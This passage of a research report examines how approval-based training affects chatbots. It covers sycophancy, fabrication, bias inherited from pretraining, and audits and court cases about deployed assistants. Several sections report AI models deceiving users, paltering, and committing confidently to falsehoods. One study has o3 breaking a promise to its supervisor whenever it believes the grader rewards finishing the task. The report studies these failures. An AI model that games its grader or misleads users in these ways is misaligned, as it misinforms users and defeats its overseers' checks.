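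In a live test, a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased it by 28%. The replies became more cheerful, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept ending its replies with needless goodbyes, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

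This is much milder than the simulated manipulation, possibly because the other two rewards limited the effect. However, the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. They don't report whether the more popular models made more false statements.

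### Claims about products before and after RLHF

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured false statements directly. They use "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for statements made without regard to whether they are true. Their test puts an assistant in a virtual shop where the user can see only the prices and asks for a product with a certain feature. The researchers changed what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded whether it claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF for user satisfaction:

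| What the product data says about the feature | Claims it before RLHF | Claims it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The row for features not stated measures the kind of fabrication seen in the invented numbers of the iPhone charger example. A "yes" from the assistant also became much less informative. The three conditions were equally common in the test, so the product data supported about 73% of the positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. After training, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before.

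Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies deception most when the truth is unknown. This holds for the odds of a false claim, which rose about 21-fold when the data didn't show whether a feature was present and 16-fold when it showed the feature was absent. But the rate of false claims rose fourfold in the first case and almost sixfold in the second, so by that measure training amplified deception more when the truth was known. Missing information can't explain most of the false claims about absent features, because the assistant had the correct answer in its input.

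### An index of indifference to truth

To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it represented as true, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its beliefs. They asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief p, between 0 and 1. Its claim y is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is

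BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. r is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose a model gives four statements beliefs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Its index depends on which of them it tells the user are true:

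| Statements it claims are true | Correlation r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A consistent liar gets the same low index as a sincere speaker, because a liar also has to keep track of the truth. The two differ only in the sign of r. At the other extreme, the index is undefined for a model that answers yes to everything.

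RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues report that the model's beliefs still followed the product data after training, but its claims followed those beliefs much less. In this report's terms, the model became less honest as well as less truthful. This conclusion depends on treating the model's multiple-choice probabilities as its beliefs, which is convenient but open to dispute.

The trained assistant also misled users more often with true statements, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. In their example, from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, the reply mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. Before RLHF, paltering damaged users' purchases about as much as unsupported claims did. Afterwards, it was the most damaging of the four habits measured. The increases were smaller outside the marketplace, with paltering rising by 57.8% in the marketplace and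 by 7.9% in a wider set of 2,400 scenarios. An AI judge produced these figures, and people who labelled the same kinds of text often disagreed with one another.

### Friendliness without a reward

Users also like warmth, and developers can train a model to be warm without rewarding it for user approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

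All five became less accurate. On average, error rates rose by

- 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA),
- 8.4 points on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA),
- 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and
- 4.9 points on general knowledge (TriviaQA).

The overall increase was 7.43 points, which is smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats the larger range and includes an example. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin in April 1945. The warm version replied that many people believe he did escape and that declassified documents support the idea.

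The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The extra errors therefore tend to occur when a correct answer would contradict the user, especially if the user is unhappy.

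Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above to 13 points below those of the original models. The warm models, except for the smallest, did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect of warmth training to 6.99 points.

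The control rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause, but it doesn't fully isolate warmth, because the two styles may differ in other ways. The researchers also checked only 50 of the rewritten replies by hand, so some rewrites may have softened a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being warm and avoiding disagreement often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other. This resembles the persuasion experiments, in which a style with more factual claims also produced more false ones. Commercial developers face the same trade-off, and OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

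### Learning what the grader wants

A model that earns approval may have learned to be useful, or to work out what its grader rewards. Both produce the same replies as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped.

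Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
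| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

With more RL, the model's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. When it believed that honesty earned the reward, the late version was more honest than the earlier one. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents about finishing the task didn't create the habit. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

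The grader here is an automatic program that scores code, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot rated by users. If they do, a model's good behaviour in tests could depend partly on its belief that someone is grading it.

Training can also change how firmly a model commits to a falsehood. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely their answer was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 unethical answers, without any instruction to deceive. On two deception benchmarks, its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10, while its reported belief in them hardly changed. The share of these answers with a commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on one benchmark and from 8% to 37% on the other.

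Asad and colleagues call this preference fine-tuning, but the model imitated chosen answers and received no human approval. Both measures are also self-reported by the model. The connection with approval comes from a separate test, in which people compared two deceptive answers to the same question. In 78% of cases, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer with higher commitment, so a reward based on their choices could also favour that answer.

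### When RLHF reduces falsehood and harm

RLHF has also made models safer, as in Anthropic's training for harmlessness, and has helped to reduce hallucination. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The share of morally wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% before RLHF to about 38% or 40% afterwards, depending on the training method. However, their accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell, by an average of 25%.

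Most of that loss came while the models were simply imitating the replies that people had preferred, before they learned from any comparison between replies. Toxic language rose slightly during imitation, because some of the preferred replies were toxic. It fell again when the models learned from comparisons with the rejected replies, which were toxic more often, so overall it hardly changed.

The evidence on sycophancy is also mixed. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used a public reward model, Starling, to pick the highest-scoring of several replies to people who wanted feedback on poems. Sycophancy fell as the number of candidate replies grew. A model trained with RL on the same reward was only slightly more sycophantic than before the training.

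Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what determines the direction. Take a user with a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, and C the same average over the replies that correct the user. The KL formula then gives

new share of agreement = pA / [pA + (1 − p)C],

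so sycophancy rises if A is greater than C and falls if it is smaller. The change is also small when p is close to 0 or 1. A starting model that almost never accepts a particular falsehood gives the reward little to amplify.

Comparing average rewards isn't always enough to predict whether training will make a model agree with users more or less often. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, one in ten agreeing replies is charming enough to earn 4, and the other nine earn nothing. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training with a penalty weight β of 4 lowers this to 19%. With a β of 1, the charming replies become much more common and agreement rises to 37%. A developer who tests a lightly trained model could therefore see agreement fall, only for it to rise with more training.

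Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several new replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

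The people who give the ratings affect which questions fall into that minority. Someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions than when independent raters judge the answers, although they haven't tested this. Thumbs-up ratings always come from the user who asked the question, and that user may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

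## Measurements of social bias inherited from pretraining

User ratings can correct only what users notice, and a stereotype is hard to see in a single reply. If an assistant suggests that Ben lead a workshop on management and that Julia lead one on weddings, neither suggestion is false, rude or obviously unhelpful. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many such replies.

### How word frequencies become stereotypes

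Pretraining teaches a model how often words occur together. Suppose that 80 of every 100 sentences beginning "The engineer said that" continue with "he" and 20 with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability p and "she" 1 − p, its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. The model can learn this association from a corpus that never claims men make better engineers. Unlike a copied myth, the association can come entirely from true sentences, so fact-checking the corpus would not remove it.

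Apsel and Jones (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that some psychologists explain human bias similarly. On this account, people automatically learn what tends to occur together, regardless of their beliefs. The process isn't specific to social groups. For example, the word "cause" is neutral in meaning but picks up a negative association because it so often appears near words such as "damage" and "illness".

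By the KL formula, task training that rewards "he" and "she" equally leaves the odds of "he" to "she" after "engineer" at 4 to 1. A system that always writes the most probable word then makes the association stronger, because it writes "he" every time instead of 80% of the time.

Henderson and colleagues found bias in dialogue datasets as early as 2017. They ran automatic classifiers over four popular datasets, and over replies from HRED, an end-to-end model they had trained on the Twitter conversations:

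| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit politics discussions | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Technical support for Ubuntu | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED, replies sampled at random | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| HRED, most probable replies | 0.01% | 0.21% |

When HRED sampled replies according to its probabilities, it reproduced the rates in its training data fairly closely. Choosing the most probable replies almost eliminated the insults, presumably because any particular insult is an unlikely answer to a given message. For a majority association, such as "he" after "engineer", the same setting has the opposite effect. A system can therefore become politer and more stereotyped at once, and a filter for insults wouldn't detect the change. (The classifiers also made mistakes. They flagged "killing a process", which is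 how programmers describe stopping a program.)

Henderson and colleagues had a language model continue sentences after the names of 100 professions. After stereotypically male professions, 75% of the gendered words were male. After stereotypically female ones, 72% were still male, so the corpus's overall skew toward male words outweighed the stereotypes. They then retrained the model with word representations that other researchers had adjusted to remove gender bias. The male shares fell by only one or two percentage points, probably because the model relearned the associations from its corpus.

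Models can also acquire biases that were not in the corpus. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that make repeated decisions. According to a review, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), the models came to favour some groups over others even though the groups were new to them and the researchers had controlled the candidates' quality. Cleaner pretraining data alone wouldn't prevent such biases.

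### Three ways to test for bias

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) includes questions about short scenes that don't contain the answer. For example, a question in this style might describe a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old at a bank, then ask which of them had forgotten a password. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A paired version adds the missing fact, to check that the model can still answer when it should. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 98% of the ambiguous questions correctly. But a model can do well on the ambiguous questions by learning to decline whenever a question compares two groups. BBQ therefore gives little indication of how a model behaves when a user asks for a recommendation and it has to choose.

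Bai and colleagues adapted a second kind of test from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. One item gives the model two names, Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office", and asks it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

(share of family words given to Julia) + (share of work words given to Ben) − 1,

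so it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. In an example from the preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. When GPT-4 had to label words "black" or "white", it gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", which is the maximum score. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

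A high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a strong association. If Julia is only slightly more probable than Ben after each family word, a model that writes the more probable name will pair every family word with Julia. The words can also have other meanings, since "black" and "white" are colours as well as racial terms.

The third method presents the same message in two dialects without mentioning race. One version might read "she be working late" and the other "she's usually working late". Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used this method with African American English and Standard American English in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues' summary of the results, several widely used models were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans,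 the same models described them positively.

The dialect method misses bias against groups whose writing has no recognisable features. Comparing a single pair of dialects also can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to non-standard grammar, although the speaker would be worse off either way.

### Stated and hidden bias

Alignment training (fine-tuning and RLHF intended to make a model helpful and harmless) usually reduces stated bias, which appears in answers to direct questions about a group. It has much less effect on hidden bias, which appears in indirect tasks such as the association and dialect tests.

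Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, measured hidden and stated bias in six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured hidden bias by asking each model to complete sentences such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" with names from a mixed list. They measured stated bias by filling the blanks with the groups themselves and asking whether the model agreed. The table gives the lowest and highest share of stereotyped answers among the six models.

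| Stereotype | Stated | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0–55% | 73–100% |
| Gender and career | 0–38% | 48–94% |
| Disability | 0–17% | 49–91% |
| Age | 0–7% | 45–86% |
| Gender and science | 0–14% | 43–79% |
| Race | 0–1% | 27–46% |

The two columns have different baselines. An unbiased model would agree with none of the stereotyped statements, but it would still produce a stereotype half the time if it filled the blanks at random with one name from each group. Compared with that 50% baseline, the results for race show no hidden stereotype, and the other gaps are smaller than they look.

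Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data to see what alignment training changes, which comparing finished models doesn't show. Stated bias fell steadily during training, almost to zero in the larger model, while hidden bias stayed within the same range.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that hidden bias can increase after alignment. They tested Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's alignment training, using stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and unpleasant words. The model's agreement with statements of these stereotypes fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in an association test, where an unbiased model would score 50%, its stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

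To find out why, the researchers took the 8-billion-parameter version's internal activations for "black" and "white" in the association test and copied them into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's activations pushed the answer towards colour, while the unaligned model's left it roughly balanced. When the researchers replaced the aligned model's activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model avoids racial stereotypes only when it represents the topic as race.

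Much of the 91.4% may reflect associations with the colour black, which would make the result less worrying. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned 70B model made stereotyped pairings only 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased 50%. This matters for dialogue systems because customers are much more likely to give a name than to be described as "black" or "white".

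### Results that don't fit the pattern

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that alignment training leaves hidden biases intact and that these biases grow with model size. Newer evidence is less uniform. Apsel and Jones repeated the word association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and its reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, but these are separate models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

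Reasoning didn't reduce the associations of neutral words such as "cause", so it probably gives some models a chance to recognise a stereotype and avoid it, rather than weakening learned associations in general. A company that turned reasoning off to get faster replies would lose this benefit.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models on seven kinds of task and argue that alignment suppresses bias mainly where a prompt looks like a bias test. Some of their figures conflict with this. When prompts openly asked the models to choose between members of two groups, the models refused 16.1% of the time, and 98% of the choices they made were stereotyped. On sentence completion, which the researchers class as an indirect test, 81.5% were stereotyped. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 100% on the open choices and 57% on sentence completion. Bias evidently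 depends on the task, but asking openly doesn't always produce the less biased answer.

Alignment training doesn't always reduce stated bias by much. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) combined 38 human rights with 213 identities and asked four models whether each group had each right. The models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases before alignment training and 9.85% afterwards. Some of these failures may be accurate descriptions of the world, since not every group can exercise every right in practice. The models failed less often when the statement said that a group *should* have the right.

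### Over-correction

Alignment training can also push answers too far in the approved direction. Kumar and colleagues found that models refuse insulting stereotypes more often than flattering ones. In a fill-in-the-blank task about caste, the models refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive ones, such as "pure". When they did answer, they almost always chose the stereotyped group, so their answers to the positive prompts still ranked some castes above others.

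Some of the models that Bai and colleagues tested favoured gay candidates, which reverses the traditional prejudice but still treats candidates unequally.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to answer 406 survey questions as particular kinds of people would, then compared the results with real survey data. The models tended to give kinder and more socially approved answers than people did. The average shift was small, with a win rate of 0.527, where 0.5 would match the human answers. The shift was largest on questions about avoiding harm and appearing respectable.

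Instruction tuning increased the lean toward socially desirable answers in four of the five Qwen2.5 sizes compared, so alignment training seems to be the main cause. When researchers told three models to play selfish or cruel characters, the answers still didn't fall below the human average on harm avoidance, helpfulness to others or social approval. A company that used such a model to simulate difficult customers would probably get simulated customers who are too nice.

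### Do better reward models have less bias?

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

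When the researchers trained their own reward models on about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 pairs or more, the Llama and Gemma models came much closer together, but a model built on Qwen remained different from both. A pretrained model's associations can therefore enter the KL formula twice, through the starting probabilities π₀ and through the reward r. A reward model could inherit a stereotype in the same way as a preference for "freedom" over "love", although that preference isn't itself a prejudice.

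*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) attributes more of the bias to the preference data. It tested whether small changes to the beginning of a prompt altered a reward model's choices. The base models started with different patterns of preferences, but these patterns became similar after reward training. The two results are compatible, because preference data may overwrite some inherited tendencies, add new ones and leave others almost unchanged.

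*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 reward models to see whether the best are also the least biased. One of its tests offers a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of the same sentence. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, preferred the stereotype in 51% of pairs, but this nearly neutral average combines biases in opposite directions. Converting its scores for each topic into percentages shows that it preferred the stereotype in about 64% of pairs on gender and 58% on occupation, but only 43% on race and 40% on religion.

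Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that among the 24 models with published scores on RewardBench, a standard quality test, higher-scoring models avoided stereotypes more often for race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The link for race and religion comes largely from differences between model families, so improving a given model's RewardBench score may not make it less biased.

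Different tests of the same bias can give conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied closely. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes partly by ranking irrelevant sentences above relevant but stereotyped ones, which it did in 56% of pairs. The other four models preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B no longer preferred irrelevant sentences when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

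### A controlled test of inheritance

Measurements of a finished model can't show how it would behave if it had been pretrained on different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this directly by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different collections of text. It studied how models act in the role of an AI assistant, not how they treat social groups, but both are cases of whether models inherit behavior from their pretraining text.

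The researchers changed only the text about AI. They removed most of it for one model, and for two others added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model instead of its developers. Some scenarios matched the added documents and others covered new situations:

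| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra documents about aligned AI. This later training narrowed the gap between the two models from 36 points to 25. Adding the documents about aligned AI only at the end of pretraining also worked well, so a developer may not have to restart pretraining from scratch.

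After the later training, the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The safety examples in the later training mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, not the power-seeking and deception in the scenarios, so more targeted training might have removed more of the inherited difference. The team could do only one pretraining run for each collection of text, and they tested the models with choices between two written options, which is very different from how an agent acts in a real job.

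### Advice, prices and service

The decision tests by Bai and colleagues are closer to what users ask of an assistant. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the white candidate as the executive. In other tests, it tended to suggest a management workshop for Ben and a wedding workshop for Julia, and to invite Jewish friends to a religious service but Christian friends to a party. The models refused to make about a fifth of these decisions. Bias was weaker than in the word association test but still appeared for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

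These decisions concern people the user mentions, one of whom must always get the less desirable option. They don't measure whether the system treats users themselves worse because of who they are. The dialect results are more relevant to that question, since a user's messages can reveal a dialect even if the conversation is only about a hotel.

Average task scores can hide unequal service. Suppose a booking system succeeds in 95% of conversations with nine-tenths of its users but only 60% with the rest, whose dialect it understands poorly. Its overall success rate is still 91.5%, and a developer can raise that rate by improving service only for the majority.

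Prices may be a greater concern, because here a task reward isn't neutral. Take CHAI's reward and the iPhone listed at $135, with invented acceptance rates for two groups of buyers:

| Buyers | Accept $100 | Accept $120 | Average reward at $100 | Average reward at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 60% | 4.67 | −2.67 |
| Second group | 90% | 90% | 4.67 | 6.00 |

The system earns more reward by asking the second group for $20 more. If a name or a way of writing shows which group a buyer belongs to, the system can learn to use that cue during training, much as the simulated therapy chatbot learned to recognise vulnerable users. This can happen even if the starting model has no prejudice against the second group. The system doesn't have to say anything false either, because both prices are genuine offers.

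A person who makes the final decision may not correct an AI system's biased recommendation. In hiring experiments that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe, participants who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial bias almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

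## Audits, incidents and court cases from deployed chatbots

Most of the experiments above tested a model on its own. A public chatbot also has web search, company instructions and filters on its output, each of which can remove errors or add new ones. Auditors measure the combined result by asking the public version a fixed set of questions and counting the bad answers.

### News questions in 14 languages

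The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, a request that ordinary users rarely make. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added views to its sources.

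| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% total also counts true claims whose links don't support them, so it isn't an error rate in the usual sense. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General (2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that chatbots produce errors on around 45% of questions about world events. ChatGPT's own figure, for problems of any kind, was 36%.

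A different list of 30 questions could also have given a much higher or lower overall rate. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Many errors were out-of-date facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Other answers contained fabrications. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity supplied two quotations that journalists couldn't find anywhere and changed the wording of another. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

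The assistants probably named the wrong pope because of pretraining, since nearly all recent text about the papacy in the corpus would have named Francis. Web search should correct such errors, so it must have failed too. Training may also have contributed by rewarding guesses, an explanation the EBU takes from Kalai and colleagues. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. But NewsGuard, whose figures the EBU also quotes, found that refusals fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025 and links this to the arrival of live web search. An audit of finished products can't separate these explanations.

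Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of chatbot answers in the BBC's evaluations with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance in samples of this size. The first round mostly used paid versions of the chatbots and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress.

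The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures cover products built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well out of date. But improving factual accuracy may not be enough. Jordaan reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

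### Health questions and invented teenagers

Florida's complaint also draws on audits of personal advice. In one, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, members of the public tried to diagnose a patient. According to the Florida Attorney General, people who used a chatbot got the diagnosis wrong as often as people who relied on themselves. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

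In another audit, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as distressed teenagers. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact, and in 40% they supported dropping out of high school. Clark chose proposals that a responsible adult would oppose, so these failure rates apply to difficult requests, not to teenagers' conversations in general.

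### Rare failures and large audiences

A few thousand answers are too few to detect a rare failure. If a share p of replies contains the failure, the chance that an auditor sees none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. An audit of 2,709 answers, like the EBU's, would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies 76% of the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each received one reply a week, that failure would reach 50,000 people a week.

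Incident reports can reveal rare failures, because a person who receives a one-in-a-million reply can publish it. A genuine transcript proves that the system can fail in that way, but not how often, since nobody knows how many similar conversations went well or how many went badly without anyone noticing.

Incident counts don't show which chatbots are safer, because they also depend on how much each one is used. A shop's chatbot with 1,000 conversations a week and a 1% failure rate fails 10 times a week. A service with 500 million conversations a week that fails once in a million fails 500 times. The second is 10,000 times safer per conversation but will appear in the news far more often. Reports are also selective, since a customer who never learns that a refund rule was false won't report it, and one who loses five dollars rarely sues.

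An incident also doesn't show why the system failed, because outsiders usually see only the reply. The training goal may have rewarded that reply, the error may have come from the pretrained model, or the company may have left out a safeguard that would have caught it. Several of these can be true at once.

### Air Canada, New York City and Cursor

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the rate could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

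In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the claim under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, on a fixed page or in a chat. It also saw no reason customers should check one part of the site against another.

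Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The itemised fares in the decision actually differ by C$670.88, so the tribunal made a small arithmetic error of its own.)

The record doesn't establish that this case involved an AI hallucination, though people often cite it as an example. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A scripted system with one badly written template could have produced the same sentence. So nobody can attribute the error to a training goal or a pretrained model. The missing safeguard is clearer, since the airline had not made sure the chatbot's answer matched the page it linked to.

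In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that used a language model to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news outlet, found that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and restaurants that they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. The reporters did not show that any particular worker or tenant had lost money because of the advice.

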